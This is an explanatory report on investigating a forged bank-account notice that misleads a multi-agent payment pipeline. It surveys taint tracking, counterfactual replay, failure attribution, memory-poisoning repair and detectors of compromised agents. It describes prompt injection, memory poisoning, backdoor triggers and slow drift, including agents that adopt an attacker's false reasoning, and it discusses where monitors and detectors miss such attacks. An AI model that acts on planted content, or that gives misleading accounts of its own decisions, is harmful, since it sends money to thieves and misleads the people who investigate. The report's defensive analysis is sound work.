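Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, which they built because they knew of no other benchmark that labels influence from source to sink. It has 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks, and a source influences the action in half of the 400 scenarios. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and a scenario counted as flagged if NeuroTaint flagged it in at least three of five runs.

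NeuroTaint flagged 187 of the 200 positive scenarios and 16 of the 200 clean ones. Its recall was therefore 0.935, and its precision, the share of flagged scenarios that were positive, was 187/203 = 0.921. The two combine into an F1 score of

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.928.

FIDES, which tracks trust labels, scored 0.522.

| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
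|---|---|---|---|
| Content reappears in the action | 130 | 122 (94%) | 86 (66%) |
| Content only affects the choice of action | 40 | 37 (93%) | 17 (43%) |
| Content crosses into a later session or another agent | 30 | 28 (93%) | 5 (17%) |
| Clean: source and action share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Clean: the model could have known the content anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean: all others | 180 | 1 | 94 |

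The comparison with FIDES is weak evidence about either system. A program that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, well above FIDES's score. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, which suggests that the software and the test were poorly matched. FIDES is also designed to block actions, and the existence of a path from an untrusted source can itself be a good reason to block one.

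NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same on two older benchmarks. On two versions of InjecAgent, NeuroTaint scored 0.994 and 1.000, and FIDES scored 0.993 and 0.999. Both scored 0.760 on part of ToolEmu. These benchmarks label whether an action was unsafe, so they can't show whether a program found the right source.

The fourth row shows the most worrying result for the supplier company. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged every clean scenario in which an unrelated source shared the action's topic. All twelve files in the reader's input concern the same supplier and its invoices, so NeuroTaint might name most of them as sources of the payment.

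The precision may also be too high. Cai and colleagues write that "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If this refers to the clean scenarios, the program had an easier task than an investigator, who doesn't know in advance which cases are clean. Half the scenarios were also positive, and precision falls when real cases are rare. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that Cai and colleagues' paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

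With stronger models as the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.521 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.547 for Claude Opus 4.6. These models often refused to act on the planted text, but the benchmark still counted those scenarios as positive, so the lower recall doesn't mean that NeuroTaint missed half the attacks.

Cai and colleagues also had a second model, Opus 4.6, review the 203 flagged scenarios and decide which actions a filter should block. It dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also 8 of the 187 real cases. Its instructions listed topic overlap as a reason to call a case safe, so it had been given a description of the benchmark's hardest clean cases. A company could write similar instructions for its own typical false alarms, but it would have to test them on new cases.

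The audit takes little time or compute. It took 0.25 seconds per run on average, and each question to the judge used about 457 tokens, or units of text. The logging requirements are more demanding, because NeuroTaint needs a record of every tool call with its arguments and results, all memory operations, and the reasoning the model wrote between steps.

### Running the agent again without the notice

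A stronger test is to remove the notice and run the payer again. In the workshop paper *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that claims about what caused an agent's behaviour need this kind of evidence. Someone who only reads the finished log can't distinguish a cause from something that happened to be there.

They give an example from a collection of 24,000 recorded runs. Among the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% arrived through the response of an online service, but 84.6% of all the classified tasks used that channel. The high share of attacks therefore doesn't show that the channel is especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between the channels. Nearly all the supplier company's cases begin with an email, so it could similarly mistake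 email for its riskiest channel.

For the wrong payment, the test would work as follows:

1. Restore the payer, its tools and the payment file to their state just before the payment, with a simulated bank in place of the real one.
2. Replace the notice, and every statement the other agents derived from it, with a genuine message of about the same length that gives the old account.
3. Let the payer continue, repeat both versions several times and compare the results.

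If the payer proposes the false account in 18 of 20 runs with the notice and in 1 of 20 without it, the estimated effect is 85 percentage points. Repeated runs are necessary because a model can answer differently each time. The substitute message should be about as long as the notice because a shorter history may itself change the model's behaviour.

An investigator can also change only the message's apparent source. If the payer accepts the account number from the reviewer but questions it when it seems to come from an outside email, the reviewer's authority contributed to the theft.

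If an agent had already written the false number into the payment file, removing the notice from the history would not change the decision, and the test would wrongly show that the notice had no effect. The investigator then has to restore the file as well, or start from a point before the email arrived.

Restoring the earlier state accurately is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed program instead of a language model. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. When tools failed 20% of the time, they differed in 20. Five copies of the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem.

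The saved states had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved this position too, all 24 states matched the original run. The earlier differences had not changed any final outcome, but the experiment included no model whose decisions might have changed. An investigator should first restore the state without removing anything and check that it reproduces the original run. An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model, in which case the investigator has to compare how often each result occurs.

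### Finding one document among twelve

The investigator can begin by searching the stored originals for the false account number. If only the notice contains it, the number almost certainly came from the notice, and nobody has to rerun anything.

A search doesn't help with documents that only affected the payer's choice, such as the mail that threatened to stop deliveries. The investigator can remove one file at a time, but at 20 runs per file, twelve files take 240 runs. It is quicker to remove half the files. If the instant transfer no longer happens, the responsible file is in the removed half, and the investigator divides that half again. This takes at most four rounds, or 80 runs.

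Both methods assume that one file is responsible. A thief can defeat them by sending two threatening mails, either of which is enough to trigger the instant transfer, because the transfer still happens when only one is removed. NeuroTaint's counterfactual test has the same weakness because it replaces sources one at a time. It does work when the agent acts only if it has read both mails, because replacing either one then changes the result.

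The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, handles both cases. To calculate it, the investigator adds the files in every possible order and averages the change each file causes. If either of two emails is enough to change the decision, whichever is added first causes the whole change and the other causes none, so each has a value of one half. Twelve files have 4,096 possible combinations, so in practice the investigator would estimate the values from a sample.

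*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this idea to the steps of an agent's run. Its free software reruns the agent's decision at a given step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. For steps that interact, it uses a Shapley estimate. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method was validated on only two artificial examples with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

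### Naming the agent and the step

After finding the notice, the company will also want to know which agent should have stopped it. Researchers call this failure attribution, and most of them study ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a table, instead of attacks.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the first widely used benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the decisive error in each one, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If *Z* = 1 means failure and *Z* = 0 success, then the decisive step is

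*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0 }.

The three experts spent 84 hours on the task, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. They judged the effect of a correction by reading the log, without running the corrected version.

Zhang and colleagues' best results with language models were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why the two can differ so much. An agent usually acts several times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

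Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects forward, and selects the step whose correction would probably have saved the task. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooks one of the films at step 16, and the wrong total appears at step 19. The method correctly chooses step 16, because the table contained the overlooked film.

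| Method | Failures tested | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in the original Who&When paper | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.2 reads the whole log once | Who&When | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| GLM-5.2 reads the whole log once | 300 from Who&When Pro | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 300 from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute | 6,257 from Who&When Pro | – | 90.9% |
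| RecordRoute | 218 from TraceElephant | – | 27.1% |

It isn't clear which method is best overall. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also claim the best step accuracy on Who&When, but neither they nor Deng and colleagues tested against the other's method. On the 58 failures from a hand-built system, Liao and colleagues report a lead of 3.45 percentage points, or two failures. The method in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) beat ten others, but it led the most accurate competitor by at most 3.26 points in the four main comparisons. Its greater advantage is that it used 66% to 90% fewer tokens than that competitor.

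The type of failure matters more than these differences. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's developers planted one error in each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. Planted errors are much easier to find. The same model, using the same simple method, located 17.9% of the faulty steps in Who&When and 69.7% in the selection from Who&When Pro.

In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap. Their program learns from labelled failures which words and phrases distinguish the decisive step. It located 90.9% of planted errors but only 27.1% of the errors in TraceElephant, a benchmark of naturally occurring failures. Some of this gap arose because the natural runs were longer, averaging about 27 steps compared with 6 for the planted ones, and because the program had far fewer natural examples to learn from.

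A forged notice is like a planted error in that a single false item enters a run that would otherwise have gone well. However, Who&When Pro assigns each error to an agent's step, whereas the thief's error is in a document. If the forgery is good, perhaps no agent made a mistake given what it could see, and it is then unclear which step, if any, counts as the decisive error. The company should therefore record both the document that introduced the false number and the first check that could have caught it. Here, these are the notice and the employee's reply to the wrong address.

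A wrong answer can also be far from the true step. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), many predictions for the hand-built system missed by more than 30 steps, although these tests used a small model with 7 billion parameters. The supplier company has at most four thefts a month, so a person could examine each one. At the experts' speed, this would take less than two hours. Automated attribution is more useful for a company with thousands of failures, which could use it to decide what to read first.

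### When part of the log is missing

Investigators often have to work with an incomplete record. The table lists what they could still learn in the supplier case.

| What is missing | What the investigator can still do | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' written reasoning | Search for the account number and run the agents again | Why an agent chose an action |
| The reader's report | Find the number in the notice and in the case note | Whether the reader or the summariser dropped the warning |
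| The source of a stored memory note | Compare its date and wording with earlier documents | Whether another document led to the note |
| The original email | Ask the mail provider for a copy and compare its digest with the logged one | What the email said, if no copy exists |
| The model version | Test whether the current model repeats the mistake | Whether the old model would have done the same |

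TaintBench gives some idea of how many scenarios a system misses when it doesn't keep labels in memory. FIDES, which keeps no labels after a session ends, flagged only 5 of the 30 scenarios that crossed into a later session or another agent. NeuroTaint, which stores labels, flagged 28.

Investigators can rebuild some missing links from the conversation. Luo and colleagues' method starts with the final result and connects it to earlier steps through assignments, mentions of other agents, and recurring numbers or identifiers. This works well for an account number but less well for a doubt that a summariser has deleted, because there is nothing left to match.

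A rebuilt link is a guess, so the final report should distinguish it from a recorded one. Wang and colleagues therefore propose recording how each link was established, separately from how well the record is protected against changes. In the supplier case, the investigator might mark the link between the notice and the case note as "inferred from a matching account number".

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

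The investigator could ask the payer why it paid. It might answer, "The supplier changed its account, and the reviewer approved the payment." But the payer writes this explanation after the payment, from the same records that misled it, so the explanation may not describe the process that produced the payment.

An attacker may have supplied the agent's explanation for its decision. In the MINJA attack, for example, the agent wrote the attacker's false link into its own reasoning, so an investigator who trusted that reasoning would have accepted the link as true.

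Models also seem to examine their own statements less critically than those of others. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's reasoning about mathematics and logic and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected these claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims appeared as their own reasoning. Chen and colleagues didn't ask the models to explain past actions, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that asking the payer to review its own decision is a poor way to find the error.

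Asking a different model avoids this bias, but its answer is still only an interpretation of the log. DeFA and the method of Liao and colleagues both use a model to judge what a correction would have changed. An explanation is most useful as a lead. If the payer mentions the notice, the investigator can remove it and run the payer again, but the investigator still has to test the files that the payer doesn't mention.

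### Repairing what came from the notice

Finding the notice doesn't undo its effects. The payer may have stored the false number, and the employee's confirmation could release the next payment to the same account. The company therefore has to follow the records forward and list everything derived from the notice. Let *D*₀ contain only the notice. Each round adds the records that have at least one parent already on the list:

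*D*ₖ₊₁ = *D*ₖ ∪ { *c* : at least one parent of *c* is in *D*ₖ }.

If the log recorded every link, the list is complete when a round adds nothing new. A search for the account number can catch copies that the log missed.

The list will also contain records that the notice didn't affect. For example, the summariser had the notice in its input when it copied the invoice amount, but the amount came from the invoice. The company can recompute such a record without the notice and keep the old version if nothing changes. If ordinary software copied a value, the company only needs to compare it with the original document.

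| Record | How it depends on the notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Forged notice | The source | Move it to an archive the agents can't read, and keep it as evidence |
| Employee's confirmation | Confirms the false number | Revoke it first |
| Account in the payment file | The old number, unless an agent changed it | Compare it with a version from before the notice, and restore it if necessary |
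| Payer's memory note | "The supplier's account has changed" | Delete it from active memory |
| Case note | Contains the false number | Recompute it from the invoice and the account on file |
| Reviewer's approval | Approved the false case note | Withdraw it and repeat the review |
| Invoice amount in the monthly accounts | Had the notice in the same input | Check it against the invoice and keep it |
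| Later payments to the same account | Used the confirmation or the memory note | Stop them, or contact the bank |
| Signed log of the case | Records what happened | Keep it, and add a new record with the correction |

The company should first revoke the confirmation and block the account, so that no further payment goes out while someone works through the rest. It should also remove the notice and the memory note before it recomputes the case note, because the summariser might otherwise read them again. Deleting the signed records would break the hash chain and destroy the evidence, so the software should only mark them as withdrawn.

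Repairing the records does not recover the money. The investigator can give the bank the forged notice and the record of the transfer, but whether the bank can recall the payment depends on how quickly the company notices the theft.

### Evidence that repair works

There is some evidence that leaving old damage in place leads to later failures. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's ChainSWE test, coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from a correct version, but 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp attribute 48% of the later failures to problems inherited in this way. The agents made these mistakes themselves, without an attacker, and the experimenters provided the correct version. The supplier company can start from correct records only where it can restore them from trustworthy originals.

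*Memory Poisoning Propagation and Repair Mechanism in Multi-Agent Collaborative Environments* (2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, tested repair more directly. Its simulated teams of four to eight agents worked on tasks such as planning routes and sharing resources. The researchers added 12,000 poisoned entries to about 200,000 memory records. Their software then tried to find the poisoned entries and isolate them, rewrite them or resolve contradictions between them.

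The share of wrong actions fell from 15.6% to 2.3%, and the spread between agents fell by 78.1% on average. These figures combine detection and repair, so they don't show how much repair contributed. The poisoned entries also followed patterns the researchers designed, and a real attacker might use others.

The preprint's rule for starting a repair raises a further doubt. It calculates a priority for each entry,

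*R* = 0.5 × (probability of poisoning) + 0.3 × (spread) + 0.2 × (conflict with other knowledge),

and repairs the entry if *R* exceeds 0.75. Suppose an entry is certainly poisoned and in full conflict with other knowledge but hasn't spread yet. Its priority is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the software would leave it alone. For a false account number, waiting until it has spread would be a serious mistake.

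Automatic rewriting is also a poor fit for the supplier case. The software replaces a suspicious entry with a reconstruction that looks more like a normal entry, which might be good enough for a robot's route. But an account number has to be exactly right, and a reconstructed one would also be unchecked. The company should copy the number from the payment file as it was before the notice arrived.

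## Measuring what the checks catch

The supplier company now has a check on arrival, a status for each claim, a signed log and a rule it applies before payment. It can test them by sending forged notices through the pipeline and recording the results. But published tests measure very different things, so two checks with the same score may protect against different attacks.

### Deciding what to count

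Suppose the company tests its log software on 100 altered records and 100 unaltered records that contain a false account number. The software rejects all the altered records and accepts all the unaltered ones, so its detection rate is 100% for alteration and 0% for false content. Both results are correct, because a signature only shows whether a record has changed.

Most tests count altered records, false content, compromised agents or harmful actions, and the same events can give a different result for each. Suppose the check on arrival catches one of the month's four forged notices, the other three mislead all four agents, and the payment rule then blocks all three transfers. The company has caught 25% of the false content and prevented 100% of the harmful actions. But its agents relied on a false number 12 of the 16 times they handled one of these cases. Nobody altered a record, so the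 signatures had nothing to detect.

The term "attack success rate" hides some of these differences. In most of the studies so far, it means the share of attacks that achieved their goal. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for finding compromised agents, uses it for the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. Under that definition, a rate of 25% could mean that one agent in four is wrong in every run while the majority still gives the right answer.

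Sometimes a paper gives the same figure for two different measures. Liang and colleagues report in their abstract that their prototype defence, T-Guard, blocked 94.8% of attacks, but in their introduction they give that figure for the spread of adversarial effects. If T-Guard stopped 94.8% of the spread, many attacks could still have partly succeeded.

A detector can also raise an alarm in the right case but flag the wrong memory. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives an airline-booking example in which an agent retrieves several stored memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks normal but directs the payment to a malicious address. Only neutralising the malicious one changes the harmful action. A detector that flagged the suspicious-looking memory would lead the company to delete the wrong one, so a test of tracing should count a hit only if the detector identifies the right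 memory.

### Published rates side by side

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that very few studies have measured how well defences against memory poisoning work. For checks on agents more generally, the main rates so far are these:

| What the testers counted | Check | Result | Sample | Who built the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered records | Signed records, Liu and Yu | None accepted | 27,000 records, 1,000 for each combination | Developers of the check |
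| Poisoned datasets | Provenance audit, Gyevnár and colleagues | 77.33% flagged, 2.0% of clean data rejected | 150 runs with poisoned data | Developers of the check |
| False numbers in a final report | Checks after three agents, Singh and Pawar | 16.2% survived, 60.7% without checks | 346 numbers | Developers of the check |
| Wrong answers | Sceptical verifier, Wang and Mannby | 1 of 40, 15 of 40 without it | 40 runs each | Developers of the check |
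| Sources that influenced an action | NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues | 93.5% flagged, 8.0% of clean scenarios flagged | 200 positive and 200 clean scenarios | Developers of the check |
| Agents that behaved wrongly | G-Safeguard, Wang and colleagues | 18 to 25 percentage points fewer on average | Five models, four layouts, two sets of questions | Developers of the check |
| Unsafe tasks carried out | Policy check, Safin and colleagues | None | 72 trials of 24 tasks | Developers of the check |
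| Successful attacks | FIDES | None | AgentDojo, 97 tasks and 36 planted attacks | Others, but FIDES's developers labelled the data |
| Successful attacks | PACE, Li and colleagues | 0.0% to 8.1% | AgentDojo, three models | Others, but PACE's developers ran the comparison |
| Attacker's actions carried out | Origin-bound memory, Louck | None, 50% without it | 96 trials with Mem0 | Developer of the check |

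Nobody can rank the checks from this table, because a method that rejects every altered record may accept every forged notice. The last column is a reason for caution, since developers know what their check is good at and even honest ones tend to think of attacks it can handle. For comparison, MPBench tested outside detectors, and the best of them missed about a third of the attacks.

### Four forgeries among 2,000 cases

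NeuroTaint's scenarios were half positive and half clean, while only 4 of the supplier company's 2,000 monthly cases involve a forgery. Let *q* be the share of forged cases, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of alerts that are real is then

*d* × *q* / (*d* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*)).

With NeuroTaint's detection rate of 93.5% and an assumed false-positive rate of 5%, the company would get 0.935 × 4 = 3.74 true alerts a month and 0.05 × 1,996 = 99.8 false ones. Only 3.6% of the roughly 103.5 alerts would be true. In a test with equal numbers of forged and clean cases, 94.9% of the same detector's alerts would be true.

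Raising the detection rate hardly changes this. Even a detector that caught all four forgeries would be right in only 3.9% of its alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false alerts also have to fall to 3.74 a month, which requires a false-positive rate of

3.74 / 1,996 = 0.19%,

or about one false alarm in 534 clean cases.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a month | Share of alerts that are real |
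|---|---|---|
| 8%, NeuroTaint's rate in its own test | 160 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 100 | 3.6% |
| 2%, the rate of the dataset audit | 40 | 8.6% |
| 1% | 20 | 15.8% |
| 0.19% | 4 | 50% |

Whether 100 false alerts are too many depends on what each alert triggers. If each leads to a five-minute telephone call, the company spends less than nine hours a month on them. If each blocks a payment until an investigator has read the whole log, suppliers will soon complain. Employees who find about 27 false alarms for every real one may also stop looking carefully. The rule that holds every notice of a changed account does better, with 4 forgeries among 40 calls, because it applies only to the few cases where the theft is possible.

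The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per case. Suppose a detector has a published false-positive rate of 1% per step and judges each of ten steps in a case separately. If the errors are independent, a clean case has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm. The company would then have to look into about 190 clean cases a month.

### What zero failures can show

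Liu and Yu's software accepted no altered record in any set of 1,000 trials. This doesn't prove that the true acceptance rate is zero. If the software accepted one altered record in 1,000 on average, a set of 1,000 trials would still show no failures 37% of the time.

A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, a range of true rates compatible with the observed count. For zero failures in *n* independent trials, its upper end is

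*z*² / (*n* + *z*²),

where *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 1,000 trials, this gives 3.84 / 1,003.84 = 0.38%.

| Trials without a failure | True failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 24 | 13.8% |
| 40 | 8.8% |
| 72 | 5.1% |
| 150 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% |

The trials have to be independent, and many are not. Safin and colleagues got their 72 unsafe trials by running 24 tasks three times each. If the three runs of a task always end the same way, the test has only 24 independent results, and the upper limit is 13.8% instead of 5.1%.

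The same calculation applies to rates above zero. NeuroTaint's detection rate of 93.5% is compatible with a true rate between about 89% and 96%, and its false-positive rate of 8.0% with one between 5.0% and 12.6%. The 5% false-positive rate used in the rarity calculation is therefore at the optimistic end of that range.

These intervals only describe chance variation among cases like those in the test. Liu and Yu write that theirs isn't an "open-world security guarantee". Their software applies fixed rules, so a missing rule might let through every record altered in a certain way. For example, they didn't test deleting the last record of a chain. The remaining records would still pass every comparison, and more trials with the other alterations wouldn't reveal the problem.

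Cai and colleagues exclude attacks that use images or look-alike characters, so their 93.5% may not apply to a forged notice that arrives as a scanned page. The choice of attack can matter more than the number of trials. Liang and colleagues tried two published attacks on three multi-agent systems, and neither succeeded, so anyone who tested only those two would have reported a perfect defence. An attack that Liang and colleagues designed for such systems succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts, depending on the conditions.

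### Why a second checker adds less than expected

Suppose a checker misses 20% of forged notices. If a second checker also misses 20%, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of forged notices will get past both. Two checkers built on the same model will probably miss more than that, because they were trained on the same data and tend to accept the same texts.

For illustration, say that 15% of forgeries contain nothing that this model can recognise as wrong. Of the remaining 85%, it misses about 5.9% on each reading because its answers vary. One reading then misses

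0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059 = 20%,

and two readings miss

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² = 15.3%.

More readings bring the rate closer to 15% but never below it, because they remove the model's random mistakes but not those it makes consistently. Giving one copy the role of a strict auditor may change what it looks for, but both copies still read the same forged notice. The later checks in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline also mostly flagged errors that the first check had already found.

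False alarms also add up if the company acts whenever either checker flags a case. Two checkers that each flag 2% of clean cases would together flag up to 4%, or about 80 cases a month.

Requiring both checkers to raise an alarm reduces false alerts but misses more forgeries. If each catches 93.5% of forgeries, has a 5% false-positive rate, and makes mistakes independently of the other, false alerts would fall from 100 to 5 a month and 41% of alerts would be real. The two would still catch 87% of forgeries. But if the checkers share a model, the same oddly worded genuine invoices will probably trigger both, and most of the false alerts will remain.

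The company can measure the overlap by giving both checkers the same 400 forged notices. If each misses 80 and their errors are independent, both should miss about 16 of the same notices. In the example above, both would miss about 61. A second checker that uses different evidence, such as the payment file or a telephone call, should miss fewer of the notices that the first one misses.

### Detectors that look for compromised agents

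Some researchers look for misbehaving agents in the pattern of messages instead of checking each text alone. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) describes one reason, which comes from the developers of a detector called GUARDIAN. They argue that letting agents vote on who is compromised ignores how the agents depend on each other. An agent that has already accepted a false claim from a neighbour will vote as if the claim were true.

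G-Safeguard is an early detector of this kind, and it works in rounds:

1. After each round of messages, a text model converts what each agent has written into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for the messages between each pair. The agents become the nodes of a graph, and their exchanges become the links.
2. A graph neural network, a model that learns from connected data, updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that wrote to it.
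3. The network calculates the probability that each agent is compromised.
4. The software cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so that nobody reads their messages in the next round.

The second step has the form

new *h*ᵢ = COMB(*h*ᵢ, AGGR{ψ(*h*ⱼ, *e*ᵢⱼ)}),

where *h*ᵢ are the numbers for agent *i* and *e*ᵢⱼ those for the messages between agents *i* and *j*. The function ψ combines a neighbour with its messages, AGGR pools the results for all neighbours, and COMB merges the pool with the agent's own numbers. An agent can therefore stand out because its messages don't fit those around it, even if each looks normal alone.

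Wang and colleagues trained the detector on runs in which they knew who the attackers were. They then measured how many agents behaved wrongly, first at the start and then after three rounds of messages. Some of the results show how much the benefit varies:

| Attack and setting | At the start | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated instructions, DeepSeek-V3, star | 6.7% | 45.8% | 7.3% |
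| Manipulated instructions, GPT-4o-mini, star | 29.1% | 48.8% | 29.1% |
| False memory, Claude 3.5 Haiku, star | 11.7% | 47.2% | 36.2% |
| Malicious tool, Claude 3.5 Haiku, star | 6.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

The first row uses MMLU and the second CSQA, both sets of multiple-choice questions. In these two rows, G-Safeguard stopped nearly all the spread but didn't repair the agents that were wrong from the start. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks spread further with the defence than without it in all four layouts. The abstract's claim that G-Safeguard recovers over 40% of performance after prompt injection describes the best cases. On MMLU and CSQA, the reduction exceeded 40 percentage points in 3 of 40 combinations of model and layout, all with DeepSeek-V3.

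The detector transferred fairly well to other systems. The training runs used only GPT-4o-mini, but under memory attacks the detector's accuracy in recognising attackers was mostly above 75% with other models. It exceeded 80% in CAMEL, a framework that gives agents different roles. These figures may be less impressive if accuracy means the share of agents classified correctly, because a detector that never flags any agent is 87.5% accurate when one agent in eight is compromised.

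A version trained on groups of eight agents also worked in groups of 20 to 80. Among 65 agents, it reduced the share that behaved wrongly after three rounds from 50.8% to 11.5%. All these models are now old, and so are the message styles from which the detector learned to recognise attackers.

New kinds of attack are harder for G-Safeguard to handle because it needs labelled examples of compromised agents. According to *BlindGuard* (2025), relying on such examples is often impractical, so its detector trains without them. It learns what agents, their neighbours and the whole system normally look like, then cuts the links of agents that deviate. GUARDIAN compresses the graph, tries to reconstruct it, and treats badly reconstructed parts as suspicious.

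*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tests a detector of this unlabelled kind on six datasets, with agents arranged in chains, trees, stars and random layouts. It uses G-Safeguard as an upper bound for what methods without labels can achieve. One of its measures is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal agent. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks agents, but the company can't calculate its false alarms until it also chooses a threshold.

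The tests always label the three agents with the highest scores as attackers, so that the results can be compared with earlier work. In the supplier company's pipeline, this rule would flag three of the four agents in every case, including the 1,996 clean cases. A company would therefore need to use a score threshold that allows for flagging no agents, and to measure the false-positive rate itself.

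*SAIGuard* (2026), a newer detector, simulates the state of the communication and is designed to act before damage spreads. Its evaluation includes G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and several general methods for finding anomalies in graphs. Acting earlier would address a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge in G-Safeguard, which identifies attackers only after some agents are compromised. In the supplier pipeline, each agent may write only once, so a check at the end of the round would come after the payment.

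The forged notice poses a more basic problem for message-graph detectors because none of the four agents is an attacker. They all repeat the same false number in ordinary business language, so their messages are consistent with one another. These detectors are probably more useful where agents exchange many messages and a compromised agent has to argue with honest ones.

Another approach is to check the order of tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that fetch the address for an email from memory. A successful attack had to make the agent call its memory tool and then its email tool, a sequence that was rare in harmless sessions. This pattern follows from the design of these agents, so it may not hold for others. HERMES, for example, puts stored notes into the prompt at the start of a session, so there is no memory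 call to observe. If the payer normally looks up a supplier in memory before paying, the suspicious sequence will occur in almost every clean case.

### Attacks that wait

A test can also miss an attack by ending too early. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a series of steps by an agent with memory. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The Regina researcher describes the work in an article for The Conversation that Stuff republished.

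Evaluations that looked at one step at a time could miss backdoor triggers and slow drift until their effects appeared in later interactions. An agent with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a certain request. In slow drift, the agent's behaviour changes gradually, so each step may look acceptable compared with the one before.

In some trajectories, the agent's behaviour also looked more worrying and then less worrying before the attack succeeded. A tester who saw the improvement might conclude that the agent had recovered. The study supports longer tests, but its trajectories were simulated and the article gives no detection rates, so a company can't use it to estimate how many delayed attacks its own checks would miss.

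*MemoryDojo* (2026) offers a way to set up such a test. The agent completes a series of tasks in order, one per session, and its memory carries over. If *M*ₜ is the memory after session *t*, then

*M*ₜ = U(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ) and *c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).

Here τₜ is the full record of the session, and U is the process the memory software uses to store it. Before each session, the retrieval function ρ selects the memories *c*ₜ that seem relevant to the user's request *x*ₜ. The attacker plants text in what the agent observes in an early session but can't change the user's requests, the memory software or later tool results. So if the agent behaves differently in a later session than in matching clean runs, the planted text must have affected it through memory.

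In a test for the supplier company, a forged notice could arrive in session 1, unrelated invoices in sessions 2 to 7, and the supplier's next invoice in session 8. Like Pulipaka and colleagues, the company should count separately how often the false number enters memory, how often the agent retrieves it, and how often a payment follows.

### A minimum test plan

The company should run its tests on a copy of the pipeline with a simulated bank, separate memory, and test signing keys. The tests should include enough forged cases to find rare failures and enough clean ones to measure false alarms.

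| Test | Minimum number of cases | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Altered records | Every kind of change, including deletion of the last record and replacement of the whole log | The software accepts the altered log |
| Forged notices | 400, with 100 each of obvious forgeries, forgeries without giveaways, scanned pages and delayed attacks | A payment to the false account |
| Clean cases | 2,050, including genuine changes of account | The pipeline blocks or delays a legitimate payment |
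| Tracing | 50 of the forged cases | The investigator or program names the wrong source |

If none of the 400 forged notices leads to a payment, the true failure rate for this mix could still be as high as 0.95%. At 48 real forgeries a year, that rate would mean about one theft every two years. For each type alone, the upper limit is 3.7%, because each has only 100 cases. Real forgeries are too rare for this test, since collecting 400 would take more than eight years.

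The 2,050 clean cases are about the minimum needed to show that the false-positive rate is below 0.19%, and only if none of them raises a false alarm. The company can use a month of past invoices for most of them, after confirming that the suppliers received their money. It should count genuine account changes separately, because the payment rule is designed to stop them all until an employee has called.

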